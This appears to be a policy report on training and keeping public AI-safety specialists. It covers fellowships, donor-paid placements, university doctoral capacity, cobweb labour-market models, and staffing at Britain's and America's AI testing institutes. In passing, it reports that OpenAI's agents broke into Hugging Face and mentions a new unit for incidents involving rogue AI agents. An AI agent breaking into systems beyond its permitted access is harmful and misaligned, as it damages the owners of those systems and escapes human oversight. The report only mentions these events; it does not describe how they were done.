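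Horizon's 90% figure comes from its own recruitment advertisement on Rise, a job site. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to interest donors, gives 100% for the early fellows. Neither figure measures how many fellows stayed in government, because Horizon also sends fellows to think tanks and Founders Pledge counts "policy and public service roles" together. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 150 "fellows placed", but the sentence it quotes from Horizon covers everyone whom any Horizon programme helped into the field.

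The example country should report the share of trainees who hold one of its public-interest policy posts 12 and 24 months after training. None of the three publishes this figure. The total should include trainees the country has lost touch with.

### Fellowships outside government

People can also learn policy research without working in government. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, runs three-month fellowships in which each fellow completes a project under an expert's guidance. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the work of 36 people who took part between January and April, some of whom moved into a subject that was new to them. A fellowship like this would suit an official who needs to study one question properly, such as how to define a dangerous capability in law, but three months of research can't teach an outsider how a ministry works.

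The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, trains its AI safety fellows to write proposals that a government could adopt. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes one proposal about a presidential order on advanced AI. The order sets up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before it first releases the model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them.

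The fellow wants federally funded research centres to run the tests and report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined". The last option is a good idea, since it would have fitted the hospital agent after 400 runs. The proposal's weakness is that the centres would be much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, than of AI developers. They take no money from developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A supervisor with government experience would probably raise this problem first, and the trainee would have to find an answer during the placement.

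More than 3,700 people applied for the FAS fellowship, though interest may have been unusually high because applications came during a summer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the public was arguing about how to control such systems. An earlier AAAS group of AI fellows for Congress drew over 130 applications in just two weeks, according to Knowledgespeak. A country offering paid policy training would therefore probably have enough candidates. Application numbers don't measure whether the training works, because an ineffective programme could attract just as many people if it paid well and looked good on a CV.

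### Evidence that placements change careers

The best evidence of effect comes from fellowships that have nothing to do with AI. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, studied 2,141 people who reached the last stage of selection for four American public-service fellowships. They compared those who became fellows with finalists who didn't, using up to ten years of career history from before each application and up to nine years from after it. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among finalists from the change among fellows:

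Effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

The researchers found that the fellowship raised the share of fellows working in government by 30 percentage points in the year after it ended, relative to finalists. To use invented shares, the effect would be 30 points if the share rose from 10% to 70% among fellows and from 10% to 40% among finalists. The gap later shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years.

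Many finalists found their own way into government, and 57% of finalists worked there at some point afterwards. Suppose eight of the example country's first ten trainees hold government jobs a year after training. If the American result carried over, about five of the eight would have had government jobs without the programme, so it would have added three.

The comparison is imperfect because selectors may have preferred candidates who were more likely to stay, in ways that past careers don't reveal. Linos and colleagues also couldn't tell why fellowships had this effect. Some fellowships let agencies hire fellows directly, whereas ordinary federal hiring takes 98 days on average, so easier hiring may explain part of the result. The example country could test this cheaply by offering rejected finalists a fast application for ordinary government posts. If most of them accept and do well, the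 country needs fewer fellowships than planned.

### When a donor pays the fellow's salary

American law lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Critics object that a donor can use this to bring its views into government. The dispute became public in October 2023 with a Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Several worked for senators preparing AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had long been concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

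Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought that licensing advanced AI, an idea then before the Senate, would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would cost those companies the most. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has an interest.

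Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Two Senate offices said their senators made the decisions. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

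Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called the influence covert. That is only partly fair, because Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website, where Politico found them. The funding was harder to trace, and Zwetsloot didn't say what share of it still came from Open Philanthropy.

The Washington Examiner's later report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It noted that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill on chip exports, a subject many people close to Horizon's funders care about. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some had published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments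 about AI.

Neither report contains a case of a fellow changing a policy against the office's wishes, though outsiders would struggle to find one even if it existed. Fellows are more likely to influence what an office pays attention to. A senator who gets a free expert on catastrophic risks will probably do more about them than one who gets a free expert on discrimination, and pointing out that the senator is in charge doesn't answer that concern. But an office without its own expert still gets advice from others, including lobbyists. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Zwetsloot himself told Politico that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts.

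Several safeguards exist, but each has a gap. Former congressman David Skaggs called for full disclosure. To be useful, disclosure should name the fellow's last employer and the donors behind the organisation that pays the fellow. This lets readers judge the advice, but only after the office has received it.

Pooling money from several sources limits any one donor's power. TechCongress accepts no company money, takes no more than 25% of its budget from one funder and gives funders no say over fellows or offices. But four foundations with the same outlook could still supply a program's whole budget under a 25% limit. California's fellowship for its state legislature, founded in 2009, began with a coalition of funders and a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million (Alberts, 2025).

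Letting the host office choose its fellow also helps, if the office can consider candidates beyond a shortlist compiled by the donor's grantee. An official from outside the programme should therefore sit on the selection panel. Stretton's rule, applied strictly, would bar a fellow from AI policy whenever an AI-focused donor paid her, defeating the purpose of the placement. The simplest solution for the example country is to pay trainees' salaries from public funds and accept donations only for teaching, through a pooled fund.

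### Where civil servants write the rules

In the United States, members of Congress and their staff write much of the law themselves, and a fellow in the right office can help them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication Transformer that civil servants play a larger part in developing policy in parliamentary systems. In a country with a parliamentary system, most trainees should go to the ministry that drafts the AI bill and the regulator that will enforce it.

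The case against donor-paid staff is stronger in a ministry than in a senator's office. A biased draft from one senator's office must get past many other offices with their own advisers. A ministry's draft may reach parliament without anyone outside the government being able to check the technical parts. At least one trained person should therefore work for parliament. Germany has kept its parliamentary office for assessing technology, and Transformer credits it with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch.

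A senator can hire a fellow she likes, but a permanent civil service usually fills posts by open competition. A trainee who has spent a year in the ministry might lose her own job to someone with better exam marks. The country can prevent this by holding the competition before training starts and hiring trainees as probationary civil servants. A trainee who is the only AI specialist in the transport ministry would also benefit from a central home base shared with other trainees. Fellows in the U.S. Digital Corps, a government technology fellowship, work in over a dozen agencies but share such a base, according to Greg Barbaccia, an official quoted by the programme's director, Kuang.

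A permanent civil service also employs people who already know how government makes decisions. An official with ten years in the health ministry could take the first five weeks of the course, spend four months with the institute's testing team and return to her ministry to write rules under supervision. Perhaps two-thirds of policy trainees should be existing officials like her, and the rest technologists. The measure that Linos and colleagues used would show no effect for these officials, because they would have worked in government anyway. The country would instead have to compare their drafts from before and after training, with names and dates removed.

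Officials trained this way can serve one government after another, whereas political advisers often leave with their minister. But many civil services promote people by moving them between subjects, so an official who has just learned to question an AI test may have to move to an unrelated subject for her next promotion. The ministry should let her rise in rank without changing subject for at least three years.

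## Building university capacity without producing a surplus

The example country's plan relies on ten supervisors recruited abroad. At 15% attrition, about four of them will have left by the end of 2029, and the country will need its own people to replace them. Universities can train those people, but only slowly, and they may keep producing graduates after the government has stopped hiring. American physics departments did this around 1970, and thousands of young physicists entered a job market that had collapsed while they were studying.

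### What a university adds

A doctoral student spends four years or more choosing questions, abandoning the bad ones and defending her results to people who are looking for mistakes, while a trainee on the one-year route chooses her own question only once, in the 26-week extension. Some supervisors don't need a doctorate, such as a lawyer with 15 years' experience. But an alignment supervisor has to notice when a result that looks good is wrong, and long practice on her own projects helps. Schemes that train people for jobs may produce very few teachers, as CyberCorps did.

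A compulsory course in a computing degree also normally continues from year to year, whereas a fellowship ends when its funder loses interest. If 300 second-year students learn to run a model evaluation, those who later train at the institute can skip part of the foundations stage, and teaching staff can identify every year which students are good at the work.

Professors can publish findings that a national AI institute would prefer not to publish, because the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. A professor with a permanent post can report that a company's model failed a test, or that the institute's test was too easy, but only if neither the company nor the institute controls her funding or her access to models.

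### Four ways to spend the money

A government can pay established researchers to switch fields, create professorships, start a new degree or open a doctoral centre. A doctoral centre admits a group of students each year, teaches them together at first and then finds each a supervisor.

| | When it starts to help | What the country gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships for established researchers | Within months | People who can soon supervise others | They go back to their old subject when the money ends |
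| Professorships | After about a year of recruitment | Decades of teaching and supervision | A poor appointment is hard to undo |
| New master's degree | Two years or more | Candidates for one-year training | More graduates than posts |
| Doctoral centre | Four years or more | Future supervisors and researchers | Students occupy supervisors whom other trainees need |

The last risk matters most to the example country before 2030. A doctoral student takes one of a supervisor's three places for four years. In the headcount model, three people would train in that place, one a year from 2027 to 2029, and after placement and attrition about 1.5 of them would be in post at the end of 2029. Ten doctoral students starting in early 2027 would reduce the country's 90 specialists by about 15. The country should begin with two or three doctoral students and spend more of its early money on established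 researchers.

A government could also look for doctoral students in machine learning who would like to move to an alignment question. A small grant may be enough to persuade them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, for research on how AI systems with different objectives can cooperate. The foundation no longer pays tuition or living stipends, and it awards the fellowship for one year at a time, with extensions if its budget allows. These terms can help a student who already has funding to change topic, but they don't cover living costs, so a government that wants additional doctoral students will have to pay their stipends itself.

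### American physics after Sputnik

In the 1950s, American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The ratio came from a careful study by Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher, but people who repeated it left out his warnings. Kaiser (2012) explains in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the ratio covered engineering, agriculture and health, but excluded science and mathematics. Counting science and mathematics instead of agriculture and health cut the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten, and in physics the United States was ahead by two to one. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used the ratio in radio talks. Kaiser (2020) told students at MIT that he had found Bethe's script, with pencilled questions in the margin about where the number came from.

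The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education in subjects that mattered to defence. The act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships in its first four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser calculates that the act raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in these fields by 70%. The true figure was probably a little lower, because the act also supported area studies, such as the study of the Soviet Union.

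Universities expanded to take the students, and the number of institutions awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 by 1970. At the placement service of the American Institute of Physics, employers outnumbered job seekers until the mid-1960s. By 1968 there were almost four job seekers for every advertised position, and in 1971 there were 1,053 job seekers for 53 jobs.

Those figures cover one placement service, and many of the 1,000 or so people left over presumably found work elsewhere. But the same service had recorded a shortage of physicists only a few years earlier, so the reversal was real. Students noticed it too, and the number of physics doctorates fell by 47% from its peak in 1971 to 1980, while doctorates in all subjects fell by 8%.

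The US government reduced its support for universities and their students for several reasons at once. Defence Department auditors doubted that funding basic university research had been worth the money. The army needed soldiers for Vietnam, so draft exemptions ended for undergraduates and then for graduate students. Inflation and better relations with Moscow led to cuts in defence and education. The government had funded both the students and much of the research that employed them, so its cuts reduced jobs just as its earlier fellowships were producing more applicants. The example country has the same weakness, because a single finance ministry will pay for both its training and its posts.

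Physicists had encouraged the expansion. In *Why There Is a Job Shortage*, Gruner recalled in 1970 that "we all believed" demand for scientists with doctorates was inexhaustible. People had even argued that research deserved more funding because it trained students, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results. A decade later, in *Physics manpower*, Alpher, Fiske and Porter described a generation that had grown used to "automatic careers".

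Rapid growth may also have changed what students learned. Doctoral students at Caltech kept shared notebooks about their oral exams from 1929 to 1969. In the 1930s examiners asked them what quantum mechanics implied about the world as well as how to calculate with it. By the early 1950s students were complaining that they had studied the paradoxes of quantum mechanics for nothing, because examiners only set standard problems. Kaiser links this change to class size, although the practical habits of wartime research may explain part of it. Standard problems are much quicker to mark than arguments, so supervisors in an alignment programme with too many students each would be tempted to make the same change. If they did, they would stop teaching the judgement that their graduates most need.

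Britain and Canada avoided the worst of the surplus. In the decade after Sputnik, the number of physics doctorates in Britain grew only as fast as the number of doctorates overall, and in Canada it grew more slowly. The United States later repeated its mistake. A division of the National Science Foundation predicted another shortage of scientists from a study that looked only at supply. By the early 1990s, unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with doctorates had reached double digits, and the division ceased to exist after hearings in Congress.

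### Freeman's cobweb model

Students choose a subject years before they look for a job in it. The economist Richard Freeman built a model of what happens if they judge their prospects by today's salaries, which he updated in Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out its two main equations:

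*E*ₜ = *a*₁*S*ₜ − *a*₂*A*ₜ + *a*₃*E*ₜ₋₁

*S*ₜ = −*c*₀*G*ₜ + *c*₁*R*ₜ + *c*₂*D*ₜ

*E*ₜ is the number of first-year engineering students in year *t*, *S*ₜ the starting salary of engineers and *A*ₜ the pay in other professions. *G*ₜ is the number of new graduates, *R*ₜ national spending on research and development, and *D*ₜ the output of durable goods such as machinery. The other letters are positive numbers that Freeman estimated from past data. In the first equation, more students enter engineering when it pays well compared with other work. In the second, employers pay more when research and industry are growing and less when there are many graduates.

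The cycle occurs because *G*ₜ depends mostly on how many students enrolled four years earlier. High salaries attract a large class, which pushes salaries down when it graduates. The lower salaries attract a smaller class, and salaries rise again. On a graph of salaries against the number of workers, the path winds around the balancing point like a cobweb.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the example country's universities produce ten doctoral graduates in AI a year, and employers hire all ten at $60,000. In 2027 a new programme doubles the number that employers would hire at that salary to 20. Salaries and enrolment then follow these rules, with salaries in thousands of dollars:

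Salary = 60 + 1.6 × (posts − graduates)

New students = 10 + 0.5 × (salary − 60)

Everyone who enrols graduates four years later, so the table shows every fourth year. The right side shows the case where the government cuts the posts back to ten in 2031.

| | Posts stay at 20: graduates | Salary | New students | Posts cut in 2031: graduates | Salary | New students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 76 | 18 | 10 | 76 | 18 |
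| 2031 | 18 | 63 | 12 | 18 | 47 | 4 |
| 2035 | 12 | 73 | 17 | 4 | 70 | 15 |
| 2039 | 17 | 65 | 13 | 15 | 52 | 6 |

If posts stay at 20, the market would balance at about 14 graduates a year and a salary of $69,000. Students in 2027 see a salary of $76,000, so too many enroll. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before (1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8), so graduate numbers and salaries eventually settle, but they are still visibly off balance after 12 years.

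The cut does far more damage. The 18 graduates of 2031 chose their subject when jobs were plentiful, but there are only ten posts at the old salary. Only four students enrol that year, so in 2035 the country is short of graduates even for its reduced programme. A government with fixed pay scales wouldn't lower pay to $47,000, but eight of the 18 would have no post, and prospective students would hear about it. Syverson points out that in Freeman's model, too, students can react to the number of job openings as well as pay.

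The first version of Freeman's equations explained about 90% of the variation in engineering enrolment and salaries between 1948 and 1967. Syverson extended the work to 1986 and found that research spending and relative salaries had affected enrolment, but the number of young people had no significant effect. He also noted that a surplus isn't inevitable, because employers can absorb each large class if demand keeps growing. Demand for physicists in the United States kept growing in this way until the mid-1960s.

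### Students who look ahead

Students may be less short-sighted than Freeman assumed. A student who knows that 18 people are about to enrol can work out that salaries will fall. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) built a model in which students partly anticipate future demand for engineers, and it fitted American data reasonably well. They also found that enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects.

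The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of this model. In that version, students consider the salaries they expect over a career, giving less weight to later years, and are discouraged when many others are already enrolled. Salaries depend on the number of engineers and the demand for them. As in the headcount model, the number of engineers changes through departures and new entrants.

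With perfect foresight, the example country's students would expect $69,000 in 2031, 14 of them would enrol in 2027 instead of 18, and the cycle would disappear. If they also knew that the government would cut the posts to ten, only ten would enrol. But students can't be expected to predict a budget cut that the finance ministry hasn't yet decided on.

Past data don't clearly show which view is right. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that a cobweb model of career choice fitted the data almost as well as one with forward-looking students, but the two behaved very differently in simulations. A government doesn't have to settle the argument, because it can prepare for both cases. If students look ahead, they need to know how many others are enrolled and how many posts the country expects to fill, so the government should publish both figures every year. If they don't, it has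 to control the intake itself.

The evidence on engineers also doesn't apply well to doctoral students. Most engineers need only a first degree and work in industry. A doctorate takes longer, and many people who earn one depend on universities for jobs. The National Academies' report warns that research grants can create demand for doctoral students to staff projects even when employers don't need more people with doctorates.

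Biomedical research shows how this can happen. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) explains that the expansion raised wages and employment for biomedical scientists, but that a doctorate in the field can take six years or more. A student who enrolled in 2002, when prospects looked excellent, might not have graduated until 2008, five years after the expansion ended.

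Universities couldn't sustain all the jobs that the doubling had created, according to *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career*. In a cobweb cycle, the shortage of jobs would have put students off, but applications and enrolment held steady. This was probably partly because laboratories still needed students to do the research, and partly because temporary research posts hid the shortage. The National Academies' report found that more than 80% of new PhDs in the biological sciences went on to such posts, so they had work but no permanent job. A national programme that counted people in temporary posts as successfully placed could miss a surplus for years.

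### What governments have bought for AI

Canada's 2017 AI strategy started with C$125 million. CIFAR, a research organisation, used part of it to fund chairs for AI researchers based around institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. A chair gives a professor money for research and students, which helps a university attract or keep her. This suited Canada because it already had some of the world's best-known AI researchers. A country without such researchers would have to recruit abroad. An AI chair adds to the supply of alignment supervisors only if its holder agrees to work on alignment.

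In 2019 Britain announced 16 doctoral centres in AI, with £100 million for up to 1,000 students, or about £100,000 for each place. The cost per specialist is higher, because some students don't finish and others take unrelated jobs. As a hypothetical example, if 80 of every 100 students finished and 30 of those 80 took public-interest posts, each specialist would cost about £333,000.

The British centre for safe and trusted AI, at King's College London and Imperial College London, concentrated on systems that reason with explicit models and rules. Its first students started in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made a very different kind of system governments' main concern. Their training is still useful, since explicit rules can, for instance, limit what an agent may do. But a centre can only teach what its supervisors know, and the most important problems can easily change during a four-year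 degree.

Fellowships for established researchers should respond faster. In November 2026 UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced 20 Turing AI Fellows with more than £39 million of government funding, almost £2 million each on average. Three of the awards are meant to attract leading AI researchers to the country, and the other 17 help experts in other disciplines to use AI. UKRI's examples include reading a million handwritten wills and improving the detection of neutrinos. One fellow will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for finding extremely rare events, which could help with testing models. Most of the named projects, however, would not add an alignment supervisor. A government would still do well to copy the method by offering similar awards to statisticians or experts in software verification who want to move into alignment, on condition that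 they supervise trainees.

The American AI Forge programme is closer to what the example country needs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set it up with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three research areas: making AI systems understandable to people, keeping their behaviour within limits people can check, and protecting them against deliberate attack. University teams will work on 15 problems in these areas. DARPA also promises them computing power and models on the scale leading companies use, which few universities could afford (DARPA, 2026).

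The programme is too new to have produced graduates. Universities had until 22 June 2026 to describe what they could offer, and the first round of the programme's forum has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. DARPA's announcement gives no budget or number of students, so nobody can yet compare the programme's cost with that of a doctoral centre.

Two features could cause trouble for students. NSF says the partners will revisit the list of problems every six months. That makes sense in a fast-moving field, but a four-year doctorate would go through eight reviews. The forum that will fund, guide and manage the projects also includes companies, which can provide models that professors couldn't otherwise study. But a professor may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a company that helps decide on her next grant. The example country could use such projects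 to pay for computing and research staff, and fund its doctoral students separately so that they can finish if a project ends.

Britain's planned Fundamental AI Research Lab would be funded for longer. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports that the government has offered up to £40 million over six years, plus computing time. Students who start a four-year degree in the first three years could finish it in that period, but those admitted later would depend on a new funding decision.

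### When professors leave for companies

When a company hires a professor, her students lose their supervisor. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professor had tenure. They concluded that the most likely explanation was that students had learned less about AI.

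Companies may prefer to hire from universities that differ from the rest in other ways, but Gofman and Jin tested for local causes and thought them unlikely to explain the result. Starting a company is also only one measure of what a student has learned. Losing a professor could do more damage to a small alignment programme, since a large department usually has someone else who can take over a course. If one of the example country's two university supervisors in policy leaves, the country loses half its university teaching in that field.

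A doctoral student's second supervisor, perhaps someone at the institute, should know the project well enough to take it over if the first supervisor leaves. At least two people should be able to teach each compulsory course. The university could also agree with its professors that those who leave will keep supervising their existing students one day a week until the students finish. A professor's new employer may well accept this if it wants good relations with the country, and the arrangement would cost less than finding a new supervisor halfway through a doctorate.

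### How many students to admit

A country that trains enough people to grow quickly will train too many once it stops growing, even if its forecasts are accurate. In the plan with recruits from abroad, the example country has 50 trainees in 2029, and 30 of them take posts. If it then stays at 90 specialists, only 13 or 14 leave each year. To replace them at a 60% placement rate, it needs about 23 trainees, fewer than half the 2029 number.

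The country should therefore use one-year training for its growth, because it can shrink that within a year, and build universities only for the long-term need. For each kind of post, the number of students to admit is

Intake = (attrition × posts + new posts a year) / placement rate

Doctoral intake should be based on the number of posts expected when the students graduate. The 19 research posts and nine university posts may require a doctorate. At 15% attrition, about 4.2 of these 28 people leave each year, so the country needs seven new doctoral students a year. Over four years that makes 28 students, one more than nine university supervisors can manage with three each. The intake should reach seven only when those supervisors are in post and no longer needed for the growth of 2027 to 2029.

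The number of doctoral students a country should admit depends on attrition, which it won't know for some years. At 10% it would need about five students a year, and at 25% about 12. It should start at the low end. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) notes that a labour market settles faster when employers can find people without lengthy training, for example through immigration. A country with too few doctoral graduates can recruit abroad or promote a good one-year trainee within months, but one that has admitted too many students will keep producing surplus graduates for four years.

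Temporary growth can also lead the country to admit too many students. If it added two research posts a year for four years, the formula would raise the intake from seven to ten. But the students admitted in the first year would graduate just as the growth ended, when about nine a year would be enough. The country would do better to admit eight or nine throughout and fill the early posts in other ways.

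The government also has to promise money for longer than one degree lasts. Admitting students to a four-year doctorate every year for five years commits it to eight years of funding. It should set aside all four years of each student's funding when they start, so that a later government could stop new admissions without cutting off students already enrolled. Research projects that need more staff should hire research engineers, so that a large grant doesn't unintentionally increase the number of doctoral students.

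Even a careful government may cut its programme, so graduates should be able to work elsewhere. When physicists couldn't find jobs in physics, some moved into finance, where employers valued their mathematics. Universities rarely hire people outside the field they trained in, so the example country should award its doctorates in established subjects such as computer science, statistics or law, with a thesis on AI. Every technical student should learn to design experiments and write reliable software, and spend a few months with a hospital, bank or regulator. These skills will also make it easier for the best graduates to leave for an AI company.

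## Hiring specialists and keeping them in public institutions

A newly trained specialist counts towards the 90 only if a public institution has a post for her. If the example country recruits ten supervisors abroad, the headcount model projects 30 specialists in January 2027 and 54 by December. The country therefore needs 24 new posts in the first year and 19 in each of the next two. The finance ministry has to approve the first 24 before training starts, or the trainees could be left without jobs, like the CyberCorps scholars who lost their job offers in 2025.

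In the model, 29 of the first 48 trainees take a post. If approval came six months late and a third of those 29 found other work while they waited, the country would lose about ten specialists, as many as it had recruited abroad. The ministry may worry more that all 48 will pass and want jobs. It would then employ 19 more people than planned at the end of 2027, but it has to add 19 posts in 2028 anyway.

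### What Britain's AI Security Institute offers

Britain's AI Security Institute has hired people whom AI companies also want. Xander Davies, an American who leads a team that attacks models to find weaknesses, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. He probably gave up a lot of money. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers and engineers, says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The pension column below uses the notice's contribution rate of 28.97% of base salary.

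| Level | Salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

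The technical allowance is pay that staff can spend as they like. It lets the institute pay a Level 7 researcher almost twice her base salary without raising the base salaries of other officials. The government also saves about £20,000 a year in pension contributions on that post, because it contributes only on the base salary.

Even so, £145,000 is only about $193,000. Anthropic's American fellows, who are still in training, get a stipend worth about $200,000 a year, and METR offers up to $503,000. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, and takes the figure from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. A government can't match such offers, so it has to give people other reasons to work for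 it.

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page promises access to several models before release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and to pursue research without pressure to sell a product. The institute does get early access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, the institute was the only government body outside America that could test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

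Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he says he had expected to give up most technical research when he joined the government, but found far more useful work to do outside the companies than he had thought possible. He also says bureaucratic obstacles shrank over time, because a team that gets results with some freedom tends to be given more. Irving was appealing for someone to take over his job, so he had reason to stress its attractions, but he had also worked in both AI companies and government.

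According to its *About* page, the AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. If 100 technical staff earned £105,000 each, the middle of the usual range, their salaries would cost £10.5 million, about a sixth of the budget. Raising their salaries by 20% would cost another £2.1 million. A government that spends this much on computing, support staff and research grants can probably afford to pay its researchers more.

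In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). A month later, the institute's careers page still listed no vacancies for researchers, so extra funding doesn't immediately create jobs. The same budget set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The unit will want to hire many of the same people as the institute, and Britain gains no specialists if one hires the other's staff.

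The institute accepts almost all nationalities for most of its technical posts and sponsors visas, but other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts require security vetting. Counter-terrorism checks and ordinary security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. If the example country copied these rules, supervisors who arrived in January 2027 might not get ordinary clearance until January 2029. They should start with projects that use open models and no secrets, such as the lie-detection project, while people who already have clearance do the classified testing.

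Keeping senior staff has been difficult. Irving left in 2026 to return to California for family reasons and start a non-profit alignment organisation. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has also had an interim director since September 2025. Its careers page doesn't give a turnover rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 5% or 25% of ordinary researchers leave each year. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can probably replace two leaders from within, but the example country will have only 15 people testing models.

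### The American centre's trouble with authority

The United States pays its AI testers about as much as Britain does. Mahmood puts the maximum salary for an ordinary federal employee in 2025 at $195,200, almost exactly the top British offer. Yet the American centre had only 20 to 30 full-time staff in March 2026, a small fraction of the British number. The main reason is its budget, which was $10 million in fiscal 2026, unchanged for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raised that to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress has considered a bill that would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

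The centre has also changed its name and remit repeatedly. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established what had been the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules he considered unnecessary. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some people thought this might bring the centre more money, while critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress its findings.

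The centre's leaders didn't stay long either. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and the head of the parent agency took over temporarily, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported. In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Researchers who want to publish their work or have stable leadership have little reason to apply.

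The staff who remain are highly regarded. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models, heads the safety work. But Transformer found that their tests seemed to have little influence on the government's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The British institute has no power over companies either, but it works closely with other agencies, and developers credit it in their safety documents with finding flaws. The example country can give its institute authority by law. If a hospital can't switch on an AI agent until the institute has tested it, the researcher who runs the test knows her result matters.

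The American centre partly makes up for its small size by borrowing expertise. In November 2024 it set up TRAINS, a taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. Its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says each member contributes its own experts and equipment to joint tests, and that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. A nuclear laboratory already employs people who know which answers would help a bomb-maker and have the clearance to discuss them, so it would be wasteful for the centre to hire its own for a few tests a year.

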